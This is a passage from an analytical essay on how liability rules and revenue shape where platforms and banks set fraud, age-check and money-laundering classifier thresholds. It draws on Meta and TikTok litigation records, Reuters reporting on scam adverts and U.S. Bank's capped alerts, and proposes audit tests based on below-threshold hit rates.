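Suppose a bank earns £1 on a £1,000 payment and would have to refund £500 if it proved fraudulent. On those figures, the bank should stop the payment once the chance of fraud passes 0.2%. If each wrongly stopped payment also costs £20 in complaints and lost goodwill, the threshold rises to about 4% (21/520). Splitting the refund between the sending and receiving banks also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use to collect money.

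Cases of this fraud in Britain fell by about a fifth in 2024, but that is weak evidence for the rule. It covered less than three months of the year, and many banks were already reimbursing victims under a voluntary code. Banks had known for over a year that the rule was coming and may have prepared for it. The fall in cases also does not show what share of fraudulent payments the banks caught.

The British duty costs nothing to the social media companies where many victims first meet the fraudster. The EU has agreed to make these companies pay in some cases. Under the deal, a payment firm that lacks proper fraud prevention must cover its customers' losses (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*). If a platform has been told about fraudulent content and fails to remove it, the platform will be liable to the payment firm that reimbursed the victim, according to the law firm Linklaters.

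These rules cannot have changed anyone's detection yet. A parliamentary committee approved the text in May 2026, and Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) expected it to apply about 21 months after official publication, which would be 2028 at the earliest.

When the platform rule applies, banks will have good reason to report scam adverts, because a report lets them recover their money. But even if a platform's classifier gives an advert a score of 0.90, the platform will owe the banks nothing under the rule until somebody reports the advert. If the advert defrauds ten people before the first report and two afterwards, the platform can be liable only for the last two.

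### When liability depends on knowing

If an operator pays only for the misses it knew about, as under the EU's platform rule, it can lower its costs by not looking for them. It may then avoid building a good classifier, asking users their age or measuring its errors, because each of these could create evidence against it. Critics see this weakness as the main objection to relying on liability.

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main US law on children's data, a service not aimed at children needs a parent's consent to collect personal information from a child under 13 only if it has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. An operator has actual knowledge only if it in fact knows the age, even if a careful operator would have found out. It gains that knowledge when a child enters a true date of birth or a parent writes in, but usually not when a child enters a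 false date. The Act does not require a general-audience service to investigate.

Raising the fine can give an operator more reason to switch its classifier off. Suppose the operator in the example owes 9 for each missed minor, but only if it runs the classifier, because the scores would prove what it knew. With the classifier on, it keeps the most money by acting on the 200 highest-scoring accounts. It earns 800 and pays 144 for the 16 minors it still misses, leaving 656. With the classifier off, it earns 1,000 and pays nothing. If the fine rises to 90, the most it can keep with the classifier on falls to 60, so its gain from switching the classifier off rises from 344 to 940.

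Company records suggest that this incentive is real. Internal documents from lawsuits, which Norring filed with her testimony in May 2026, include a 2020 exchange between Meta employees about how to word a question on age. One wrote, "We can't give people the ability to say they're under 13, right?" and suggested an "other" category. A colleague had been told not to offer that either, because given the ages listed, "other" would have meant under 13. Another employee understood that the company could not ask because "we'd have to delete their account".

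This looks more like a fairly accurate reading of the law than indifference to it. The employees understood that an honest answer would oblige Meta to act, so they avoided the question. An answer would also have helped Meta enforce its own ban on children under 13. In 2021, according to the packet, another employee left 10- to 12-year-olds out of a research project partly because of "risks of disclosure".

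According to the TikTok records in the packet, the company had looked for underage users. When regulators asked whether it had any model that could identify or remove accounts of children under 13, TikTok answered that it "didn't have any U13 models online". That answer was false, according to the packet, which cites a deposition by Wenjia Zhu, TikTok's global head of research and development. The packet also says that when TikTok discovered the error, its staff worried that regulators could make it delete a large number of under-13 accounts if they learned the truth. In a June 2023 staff chat, one person said that 85% of "teen" users had registered as adults.

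The packet is an advocacy document that mixes short extracts with hostile commentary. Meta has said that the lawsuits rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions. TikTok similarly complained of misleading quotes in 2024, when other internal documents became public, and said that it proactively removes users it suspects are under age. Those replies concern the lawsuits generally and do not explain these exchanges. If the packet describes them correctly, the exchanges are good evidence that a duty to delete the accounts of known children can discourage a company from identifying them, though they do not show how many children either company missed as a result.

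The same problem arose in Meta's settlement with the states. A classifier that finds children under 13 has to learn from data about such children, and collecting that data can itself break COPPA. ComplexDiscovery reports that the states gave up their child-privacy claims over data that Meta keeps solely to detect and remove under-13s, but not over data used for advertising. Meta's duty to build and test a prototype within a year depends on that concession. Meta must then set yearly targets for removing under-13 accounts, and the auditor checks the totals. But the number of removals can rise simply because more children have joined, so it does not measure the share of under-13s that Meta misses.

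The promise protects Meta only from those states. The settlement leaves open claims by individuals and school districts, and ComplexDiscovery points out that they could use the test results and annual certifications Meta prepares for the auditor as evidence. An operator in that position may prefer to measure as little as the settlement allows.

Lawmakers can weaken the incentive by penalising operators for what they should have known. California's consumer privacy law does this for sales of young people's data by treating a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age as if it knew it. Lawmakers can also make operators liable regardless of what they knew, as the British reimbursement rule does, so that a bank that switched off its fraud classifier would pay more refunds.

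Minors whom an age check misses seldom file claims, so a rule would need another way to count them. A regulator could measure the miss rate in a test on recruited families, multiply it by an estimate of how many minors use the service, and charge the operator for the resulting number of missed minors. The regulator would not have to prove what the operator knew about any particular child. The estimate would be rough, but the operator could lower its bill only by missing fewer minors or by showing that the estimate was wrong.

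### Paying for false alarms as well

Heavy liability can also make an operator too strict. Suppose a legislature sets a fine of 90 because it expects operators to pay one time in ten, and enforcement then improves until they always pay. The threshold drops from 0.11 to about 0.01, and the service misses 6 minors but wrongly stops 306 adults. If missing a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping an adult, the total harm rises from 260 to 360. With a fine of 200, the service would do best to stop everybody.

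In 2018, the US Congress passed a law exposing websites to liability for helping prostitution and sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified adverts site, then closed its entire personals section, saying it could not take the risk. Harmless users lost the service along with any traffickers.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, sees the same danger in Meta's settlement. It objects that attorneys general will be able to enforce restrictions on "age inappropriate content", even though Meta has had trouble applying such categories without also hiding information about sexuality, reproductive healthcare and abortion medication. It also objects that the settlement requires Meta to collect more data about teenagers. The error limits in the table cover only teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults, so they give Meta no reason to avoid mistaking adults for teenagers.

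Supporters of liability can reply that the operator could also be made to pay each adult it wrongly stops, which would raise its threshold just as the complaint cost k did earlier. With r = 1 and L = 90, a payment of 9 brings the threshold back to 10/99, or about 0.10. Very large penalties for missed cases therefore need not cause over-blocking, provided the payments for false alarms stay in proportion to them.

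Some laws already make companies pay a little for false alarms. British banks may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, but they must compensate the customer for any interest or late fees the delay causes. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user whose post a platform has removed can take the dispute to a certified outside body. If the body sides with the user, the platform must pay the body's fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

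For age checks, the price would be fairly easy to administer because an adult can prove the mistake with a document, though adults who refuse to show one would get nothing. For harmful posts, somebody has to judge whether the removal was a mistake, and people disagree about that. Adults who lose access would also file claims far more often than minors whom the classifier missed. If a law relied on claims for both errors, operators would pay for most of their false alarms but few of their misses, and they would make their thresholds more lenient again.

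## Does revenue move thresholds? What company records show

So far we have assumed that an operator weighs what it earns from a case against the penalty for missing it. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, but some of Meta's have become public. In late 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents on scam adverts, which the company's finance, legal, safety and other teams had written over about four years. The stories won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes republished them with replies from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone.

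In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its users saw 15 billion adverts a day that showed clear signs of fraud. According to another document, these adverts earned Meta about $7 billion a year. The table lists the main points about enforcement alongside Meta's replies.

| According to the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to come from adverts for scams and banned goods. | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and the true figure was lower. Stone did not give it. |
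| Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged likely fraudsters below that level higher prices. | Higher prices make suspects less competitive. In tests, scam reports fell and revenue dipped slightly. |
| In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million. | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. |
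| Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud. Some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. | Nothing specific. Stone said the documents as a whole gave a selective view. |
| Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. It earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk. | Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. |

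Stone answered more broadly that Meta fights fraud aggressively. He said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen 58% worldwide over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. The fall in reports suggests that users saw fewer scams, although some may have stopped reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff found that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages. The number of removals is harder to interpret, because it also rises when fraudsters submit more adverts. Neither figure shows whether Meta could have banned more of the advertisers it already suspected.

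### Counting lost fraud as a cost

The manager who wrote about the 0.15% figure urged staff to be cautious because "We have specific revenue guardrails." The permitted loss included revenue from scam adverts as well as from honest ones that Meta blocked by mistake. Suppose a round of bans cost Meta $80 million in revenue from scam adverts and $20 million from honest ones. An operator concerned only about mistakes would count $20 million as a cost, but Meta's team would have counted the full $100 million. The fact that Meta counted lost scam revenue as a cost is better evidence of a revenue motive than the size of the limit.

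Other documents lend some support to Stone's claim that the limit was not a hard one. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That fall of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the 0.15% limit on what one team could lose in half a year. Both figures could still be accurate if other teams made much of the cut, or if honest advertisers bought most of the space that the scam adverts had occupied, which would let Meta remove a lot of fraud and lose little revenue.

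Comparing the fines with revenue also requires care, because the figures come from separate documents. If the $1 billion in fines covered one year of the riskier scam adverts, Meta would expect to pay about 14 cents for every dollar it earned from them. A company that cared only about revenue and fines would then block nothing. Meta blocks a great deal, so it must also have other reasons, such as keeping users and honest advertisers. Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity work, made a similar point in an interview with Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, warning that advertising becomes less effective for every advertiser if people stop trusting adverts.

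These other costs vary by type of fraud. In 2022, Meta told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands. According to a document from that year, such scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers, which would reduce revenue. A pensioner who loses savings to an unknown investment firm has much less influence over Meta's income. An operator that follows its own L will therefore be stricter about some frauds than others, even when the victims lose the same amount.

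### Working back from 95%

A 95% threshold treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed fraud if it was chosen by weighing harms. If it was chosen to maximise profit, the ratio of revenue to expected penalty (r/L) is 0.95, so the expected penalty is only about 5% more than the revenue. If fines came to 14 cents per dollar of revenue, the remaining 91 cents of the penalty would have to come from costs such as losing users and honest advertisers.

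Both explanations can also apply at once. If each wrongful ban has an extra cost k, the operator's threshold is (r + k)/(L + k). Three quite different operators would all choose a threshold of 95%.

| Operator | Revenue r | Penalty for a miss L | Extra cost of a wrongful ban k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about revenue and penalties | 1 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Also loses a lot when it bans honest firms | 1 | 2 | 18 | 0.95 |
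| Earns nothing and weighs only the harm of each error | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0.95 |

An outsider who knows only the threshold cannot tell which of these operators chose it. The calculation also assumes that the scores are calibrated. If only 80% of the advertisers that score 0.95 are fraudulent, a ban at that score implies a ratio of 4, not 19.

Meta's higher prices also affect what the ban threshold implies. If a higher price halves the number of people who see a suspect's adverts, leaving the advertiser in place does half as much harm. A ban threshold of 95% then implies that a wrongful ban is 9.5 times as bad as a fraud that Meta does nothing about. This calculation ignores the smaller harm to honest firms that pay the higher price. Meta receives more for each suspect advert it sells, but Stone's statement that total revenue fell slightly is some evidence that the programme was not simply a way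 to profit from fraud.

A ratio of 19 is plausible, because a ban can ruin a small firm that finds most of its customers on Facebook. But an operator that mainly feared banning such firms would want an inexpensive way to distinguish them from frauds, such as identity checks. These would clear many honest suspects and let the operator act at lower scores. Reuters, however, describes the operator charging suspects below 95% a higher price.

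Meta's staff estimated that identity checks for all advertisers would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. They also estimated that Meta could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks. Meta decided to accept the checks only where the law required them. Stone said that such checks are "not a silver bullet" and work best alongside other tools, and that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified. He also said that Meta turned down one supplier because its process took too long, not because of the price. That supplier charged at least $20 per advertiser, so checking only suspicious advertisers would have cost far less than checking all of them.

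### Large and small spenders

Different treatment of large and small advertisers is stronger evidence of a revenue motive than any single threshold. Suppose that one advertiser is 60 times as large as another. Banning it might do 60 times as much harm to its owners and staff if it is honest, and its adverts might do 60 times as much harm to the public if it is fraudulent. B and H then grow by the same factor, so the threshold B/(B + H) does not change. The operator also earns 60 times as much from the large advertiser, but its expected penalty may hardly be higher if fines do not depend on the number of adverts. In that case, the operator's own threshold, r/L, rises with the advertiser's spending.

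The eight flags and 500 strikes fit this pattern, but they do not prove it. If the software wrongly flags one advert in 1,000, an honest firm that runs 100,000 adverts will collect 100 strikes, so a limit of eight would ban many large honest firms. An advertiser with 500 strikes would have the same number of strikes per advert as one with eight if it ran about 63 times as many adverts. The strikes may also have included lesser offences than the financial fraud behind the eight flags. A fair limit would apply to the share of an advertiser's adverts that break the rules. Judging how Meta treats large spenders would require that share for each account, which the stories do not give.

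Meta's arrangements with Chinese advertising agencies are easier to interpret because they concern individual adverts. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of roughly 10%. When its software flags an advert from one of their protected accounts, the advert keeps running until a person has reviewed it, which can take days or never happen. Meta's systems often stop other advertisers' flagged adverts at once. Some staff called the protection "mistake prevention", although stopping an honest advert by mistake does about the same harm whichever account paid for it.

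Horwitz tested the arrangement by buying adverts through smaller agencies that had access to such accounts. The adverts asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, which comes to more than 14,000% a year. He told the agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules. The adverts ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users. Stone said that Meta bars its Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers, and the company began reviewing the partners involved.

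In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 advertising accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month, and that more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total, but first wanted to confirm that colleagues working on growth would not object. Meta replied that the figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts. The colleague's answer is still stronger evidence than an inference from the 95% figure, because it leaves much less doubt about what the employee was weighing.

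### China before and after a crackdown

Meta earned over $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024. By its own figures, about 19% of that came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause its work after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). It later disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. At 2024 sales levels, the difference between 9% and 16% is worth around $1.3 billion a year.

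Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order it to disband, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. He also said that Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million adverts from its Chinese partners in 18 months. Lazarus reported that Stone also claimed the teams had doubled their target for reducing scams.

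The fall to 9% shows that Meta could enforce its rules much more strictly with the staff and tools it had. The reason the share rose again is less clear. Fraudsters may have learned to avoid the new methods, and a company may sensibly move staff to problems where they can prevent more harm. But Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies, to "unlock" revenue according to one document. Half of the $240 million a year in adverts from the newly admitted agencies broke Meta's rules. To its credit, Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because of the misconduct.

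In February 2025, managers wrote that Meta would stop trying to bring Chinese adverts up to the standard of those from elsewhere, and would only keep China's share of the harm from growing. Stone said this let the company focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide. But China accounted for roughly a quarter of the scams and banned products that Meta advertised, so revenue probably played some part in the low priority given to work there.

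### What happened when Taiwan raised the penalty

Taiwan provides a more direct test because the penalty for a miss changed there. About 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, had broken at least one of its rules on false advertising or banned products. In 2024 regulators demanded that Meta verify all its advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

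The theory predicts this response. The company and its software were the same, but L was suddenly far above r. The threat mattered more than the fines, which came to about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam adverts fell by 96%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29%. The two figures do not directly conflict, because the ministry's covers only investment scams and also reflects other measures, including a government system that scans adverts.

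When Meta stopped an unverified advertiser from reaching people in Taiwan, it remained lenient in other countries, where its algorithms then showed the adverts more often. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and its staff noted that the harm moved to those countries too. An operator can evidently set a different threshold in each country, depending on the penalty there.

Revenue from scammers does not explain all of Meta's leniency. Its staff also estimated that users encountered 22 billion scam attempts a day in messages, free classified adverts and other places where the scammers paid Meta nothing. The neglected reports of 2023 were about these unpaid scams. Layoffs had left fewer people to deal with fraud, and the company had told safety staff to limit their use of its computers. A company that protects its revenue will be most lenient towards scammers who pay it, whereas one that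 only spends too little on safety will neglect scams whether or not the scammers pay. Comparing the share of each kind that Meta missed would help separate these explanations, but the stories don't include those figures.

### Self-harm posts and the 17th strike

Evidence about children comes mainly from lawsuits, in which one side chooses what to quote. Six US school districts set out their case against Meta and other companies in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief asking a federal judge to let a jury hear it. The judge agreed for the Kentucky district, deciding that a jury could reasonably believe the evidence but not whether it was true. The companies then settled. The same judge's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* rejected Meta's request to win the states' separate case without a trial, and part of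 the states' own request for a ruling without one. That case also ended in a settlement.

The districts allege that Meta automatically deleted photos and videos promoting self-harm only if its classifier scored them at least 0.94. The number comes from Meta's sworn answers, so the dispute is mainly about what it means. If Meta took no action below 0.94, it would be treating a wrongful deletion as about 16 times as bad as leaving a self-harm post online, even though it had publicly promised to remove such posts.

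However, 0.94 is the threshold for deletion without human review. If reviewers make no mistakes, automatic deletion is better than review only when its expected cost, (1 − p)B, is less than the cost of a review. A threshold of 0.94 therefore implies that a review costs 6% as much as a wrongful deletion. The harm of a missed post does not enter the calculation, because a reviewer would catch it. An operator can therefore be very concerned about self-harm and still set a high threshold for automatic deletion, provided that reviewers reach the remaining posts quickly.

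The districts argue that Meta had too few reviewers. They cite a November 2020 document that put its capacity to review child exploitation images at about 30% of what it needed, though they give no equivalent figure for self-harm posts. They also allege that Meta's classifiers for eating disorders and for child sexual abuse images deleted nothing automatically, even at a score of 100%. In 2021 Meta's product managers decided against automatic deletion for child safety, citing the risk of false positives, the harsh penalties for users and a shortage of staff to handle appeals.

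Revenue is not among these reasons, and the first two would matter to anyone setting the threshold. The shortage of appeals staff is different because Meta chose how many people to hire. An operator that spends little on appeals makes each wrongful deletion more harmful, and can then cite that harm as a reason to delete less.

In the brief, the districts also claim that Meta suspended accounts for sexual solicitation only at the 17th violation. They cite testimony from Instagram's former head of safety, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, and an internal document that mentions a "17x" policy. Jayakumar called this a very high limit by industry standards. The districts also describe accounts that engaged in sex trafficking more than 15 times, a more serious charge than the one in the testimony they quote. According to the internal document, the area was "severely under-resourced". Neither passage gives revenue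 as the reason for the limit, so the claim is better evidence that Meta was lenient than of why it was.

Meta denies the allegations and says the lawsuits quote its documents selectively. It gave a similar response to an earlier complaint by the states, saying the complaint misrepresented a decade of work to make teenagers safe online, including more than 30 tools for them and their parents (Fortune, 2023).

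One related case did reach a judgment. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court concluded that Meta had designed features to keep people engaged and that these features harmed teenagers. Its findings of fact don't include the 0.94 threshold or the 17 strikes, so the court accepted a broader claim about Meta's priorities without ruling on either number.

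The judgment also describes an area where Meta raises too many false alarms. Companies send reports of suspected child exploitation to a US non-profit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards them to the police. A New Mexico police commander testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% of its reports for the state required a warrant before officers could read them, because nobody at Meta had looked at them. A false alarm takes up police time but costs Meta almost nothing, while failing to report a real case could bring Meta serious legal trouble. Meta's low threshold for reporting and high threshold for banning advertisers are both what one would expect from a company that considers mainly the consequences for itself.

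### Age checks and private accounts

The school districts make the most direct claim about age classification in their brief. They allege that Meta could have used identity documents to find out whether a user was a teenager but did not, because of "the potential revenue impact it can cause". They quote these words from an internal document without giving its date or the surrounding text. Meta may have feared losing income from teenagers it would have had to treat as minors, or from adults who would have left when asked for a passport. Either fear would make an operator lenient, but the second also reflects a real nuisance to adults.

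A comparison with the European Union makes the claim more persuasive. EU law bars companies from targeting adverts at minors, so adults there can avoid targeted adverts by claiming to be teenagers. The districts allege that Meta used identity checks to stop them. If so, Meta checked for the error that cost it advertising income but not for the opposite error, in which a minor passes as an adult. That would fit the definition of directional bias, unless Meta had another reason for the difference.

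Meta has given other reasons for its approach to age. In 2023 it called age verification a "complex industry challenge" and, according to Fortune, wanted app stores and parents to take on more of the work. According to an internal document from 2020, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, opposed asking existing users for their age because he considered it intrusive. Many privacy advocates would agree. The districts also report that Meta built an age-verification tool when Arkansas passed a law requiring one, then paused it when the law changed. That suggests technical difficulty was not the only obstacle, though it does not show whether privacy or revenue mattered more.

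In the best-documented episode in the brief, Meta considered making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default in 2020. Staff expected the change to prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages, but also expected Instagram to lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended going ahead. Only the growth team objected, citing a 2.2% loss of daily teenage users over five years. Meta did not make the change that year. It introduced a weaker version for new users under 16 in March 2021 and extended private settings to all teenagers in late 2024.

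The districts' documents show both sides of the trade-off, which a threshold alone does not. They also show why a company's stated reasons need checking. In April 2020, after an earlier decision against the change, leaders allegedly asked researchers to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers then wrote that open accounts helped new users form positive connections with strangers. That may well be true, but if the allegation is right, it was not why Meta made the decision.

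Brian Levine, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, found a similar conflict in the documents he read. MLex quotes him describing a repeated pattern of arguments between people responsible for revenue and people concerned about safety. He also described a 2023 email in which a senior policy executive listed Meta's limits on contact between adults and minors and then wrote that the company had never enforced them. If he described the email correctly, Meta effectively had no threshold for those contacts.

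### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

When a company chooses revenue over safety, an employee has a reason to leak the memo recording the decision, and a plaintiff's lawyer has a reason to quote it. Hardly anyone leaks a memo in which managers accepted a loss of revenue to be stricter. Suppose safety and revenue conflict in 100 decisions, and a decision becomes public 10% of the time if the company chooses revenue but 0.5% if it chooses safety.

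| Decisions that revenue wins | Expected to become public: revenue won | Expected to become public: safety won | Share of public cases that revenue won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 2 | 0.4 | 83% |
| 80 of 100 | 8 | 0.1 | 99% |

A reader who sees only the public cases would think both companies almost equally greedy, although one chooses revenue four times as often as the other. Bank supervision has the same problem, because records like those of U.S. Bank's caps on money-laundering alerts usually surface after an investigation has begun. Cautious decisions sometimes become known, as when OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode, but that project was already controversial.

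One reliable case is enough to show that revenue sometimes moves a threshold, so selection matters less for that question. The case of the Chinese agencies comes close, and Meta's response to the threatened fines in Taiwan also suggests that revenue can matter. The records are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, even within Meta. The documents that Reuters saw also include large targets for reducing scams and messages congratulating staff who succeeded. Outsiders cannot easily measure the results, partly because Meta worked to make scam adverts harder for regulators to find.

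Meta's rivals also depend on advertising. Consultants whom Meta hired to study the Chinese market found that TikTok was "stricter" and that Google demanded thorough identity checks. In April 2025, Meta's staff concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and has now checked more than 90% of them. Depending on advertising therefore does not force a company to be as lenient as Meta. Google may have cared more about fraud, or it may have expected trustworthy adverts to earn more in the long run. Distinguishing these explanations would require Google's internal records, which have not leaked.

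A regulator could estimate how often revenue decides a threshold by demanding records from randomly chosen operators, including those nobody has accused. If it examined 30 operators and found no such case, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one operator in ten had a record of one. The estimate would depend on operators handing over honest records, and staff who expected an inspection might stop writing down their reasons.

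## Can an audit tell a self-serving threshold from an honest one?

Staff who expect an inspection can stop writing down why they chose a threshold, but they will find it harder to hide the missed cases. An auditor can investigate a sample of cases that scored just below the threshold. If many are frauds or minors, the threshold is probably too lenient, whatever reasons the operator gives. Banks call this below-threshold testing. U.S. Bank ran such tests for about five years and stopped when the results became awkward.

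### What U.S. Bank found below its line

US banks must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, when they have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal money. U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth largest, used software called SearchSpace to choose transactions for its investigators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* describes how the bank decided how many transactions to investigate. The bank's parent company accepted the statement as true in 2018 as part of a deal to defer criminal charges.

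One part of SearchSpace scored every transaction each month for how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank fixed the number of alerts instead of choosing a score that would trigger an investigation. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. The other part consisted of 22 rules for particular patterns, and the bank capped alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. The bank had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period, and the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels", according to a 2005 document. In June 2013, a report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

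From at least 2007, staff tested what the caps were excluding by investigating a sample of alerts from just below the cut-off for several rules and counting how many led to a report. In a December 2009 memo, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such alerts had led to one. The memo gives this as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. With so small a sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 24% to 50%. In the year to November 2011, the average rates for the four rules tested ranged from 30% to 80%, and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the overall average as 50%.

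At that average, two more investigations would have produced one more report. A bank that stops there treats a missed report as no worse than the cost of two investigations. Some of the staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had too few investigators to handle the extra alerts.

In April 2012 the bank ended the testing instead, mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the official minutes left this out, partly because he knew the regulator could ask to see them. The minutes gave a misleading reason, that most of the suspicious customers would eventually rise above the cut-off and be investigated then. In the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half had risen above the cut-off.

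A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived at the bank in July 2012 and ordered an end to the cap on alerts about unusual transactions. In February 2013 staff replaced the cap with fixed score thresholds, set to reproduce the old limit of 500 alerts a month. Monthly alerts then ranged from 380 to 610. An auditor who checked only whether the bank used a cap or a score threshold would have recorded an improvement, although the bank was investigating about as few transactions as before.

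The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had asked for an independent validation of the software. But as late as 2013, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, saying that signing would not mean the colleague had validated the software. The employee noted that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

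The OCC already had some of the evidence. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave it documents that included monthly alert targets and results of the below-threshold tests. Bank officials did not disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts. Although the OCC had the test results, caps on some rules lasted until 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank began to question them.

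Under a 2015 agreement with the OCC, the bank re-examined transactions from selected six-month periods. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the reports to the suppression of alerts. Most of the others concerned non-customers' money transfers, which the bank had never put through SearchSpace. Only about one alert in 11 led to a report, probably because the look-back went well beyond the cases just below the old threshold. The bank could reasonably have decided not to investigate everything, but that would not explain why it ignored a group of alerts when half of them deserved a report.

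The authorities' penalties overlapped, and they totaled $613 million according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The Justice Department and the OCC accounted for $528 million, FinCEN for a further $70 million and the Federal Reserve for $15 million. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to act on warnings about the caps.

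The caps saved money on staff, and nothing in the agreed facts suggests the bank chose them to keep income from money launderers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the prosecutor said the bank ran its controls "on the cheap". Revenue mattered more in the case of Scott Tucker, an illegal payday lender whose accounts brought in about a tenth of the bank's $20–30 million profit in the Kansas City market in 2011. When an analyst asked about withdrawals from an account linked to Tucker's brother, a branch employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". The analyst closed the alert without a report. One valuable customer does not establish a pattern, so an auditor would also need to know how the bank treated customers who brought in little.

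### What the hit rate at the line reveals

The marginal hit rate is the share of true cases among those scoring right at the threshold. The best threshold for everyone is B/(B + H), where B is the harm of a false alarm and H is the harm of a miss. If the operator uses that threshold, the share of true cases just below it should be slightly lower than B/(B + H). Suppose an operator declares that missing a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping an adult, which implies a threshold of 0.10. An auditor establishes the ages of 200 users just below the line and finds that 60, or 30%, are minors. The operator is acting as if a miss were only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.7/0.3). If only six, or 3%, had been minors, the threshold would have been too strict. The result holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the auditor counts actual minors.

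An auditor cannot infer an operator's motive from a high marginal hit rate. An operator that sincerely considers both errors equally bad can choose the same threshold, 0.50, as one that cares only about profit and expects a penalty of 2 for each miss. But their thresholds differ when some cases earn more than others.

| Revenue from a case | Marginal hit rate if the operator weighs both errors equally | Marginal hit rate if it maximises profit |
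|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 50% | 90% |

The auditor should therefore group the cases just below the threshold by how much they earn the operator. If the hit rate is higher among the accounts that earn more, the operator demands stronger evidence before it acts against its best customers. This test would help interpret Meta's different strike limits for large and small advertisers.

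An operator might reply that its large customers are more trustworthy than their scores suggest. An auditor can check this against the sample: if so, fewer of them should turn out to be frauds than their scores predict. A better reply would be that banning an honest large customer does unusual harm compared with missing a fraudulent one. That could justify a higher threshold, but the operator should have to declare this reason before the audit, so that it can't invent one to fit the result.

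An auditor could compare ChatGPT's subscription plans. If advertising income influenced the age threshold, minors should be more common among users scored just below it on the free and Go plans, where OpenAI may show adverts to adults, than on the ad-free plans. Finding no difference would not completely clear OpenAI, because subscribers on the ad-free plans also bring in money and may cancel if OpenAI restricts them.

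### Why average hit rates mislead

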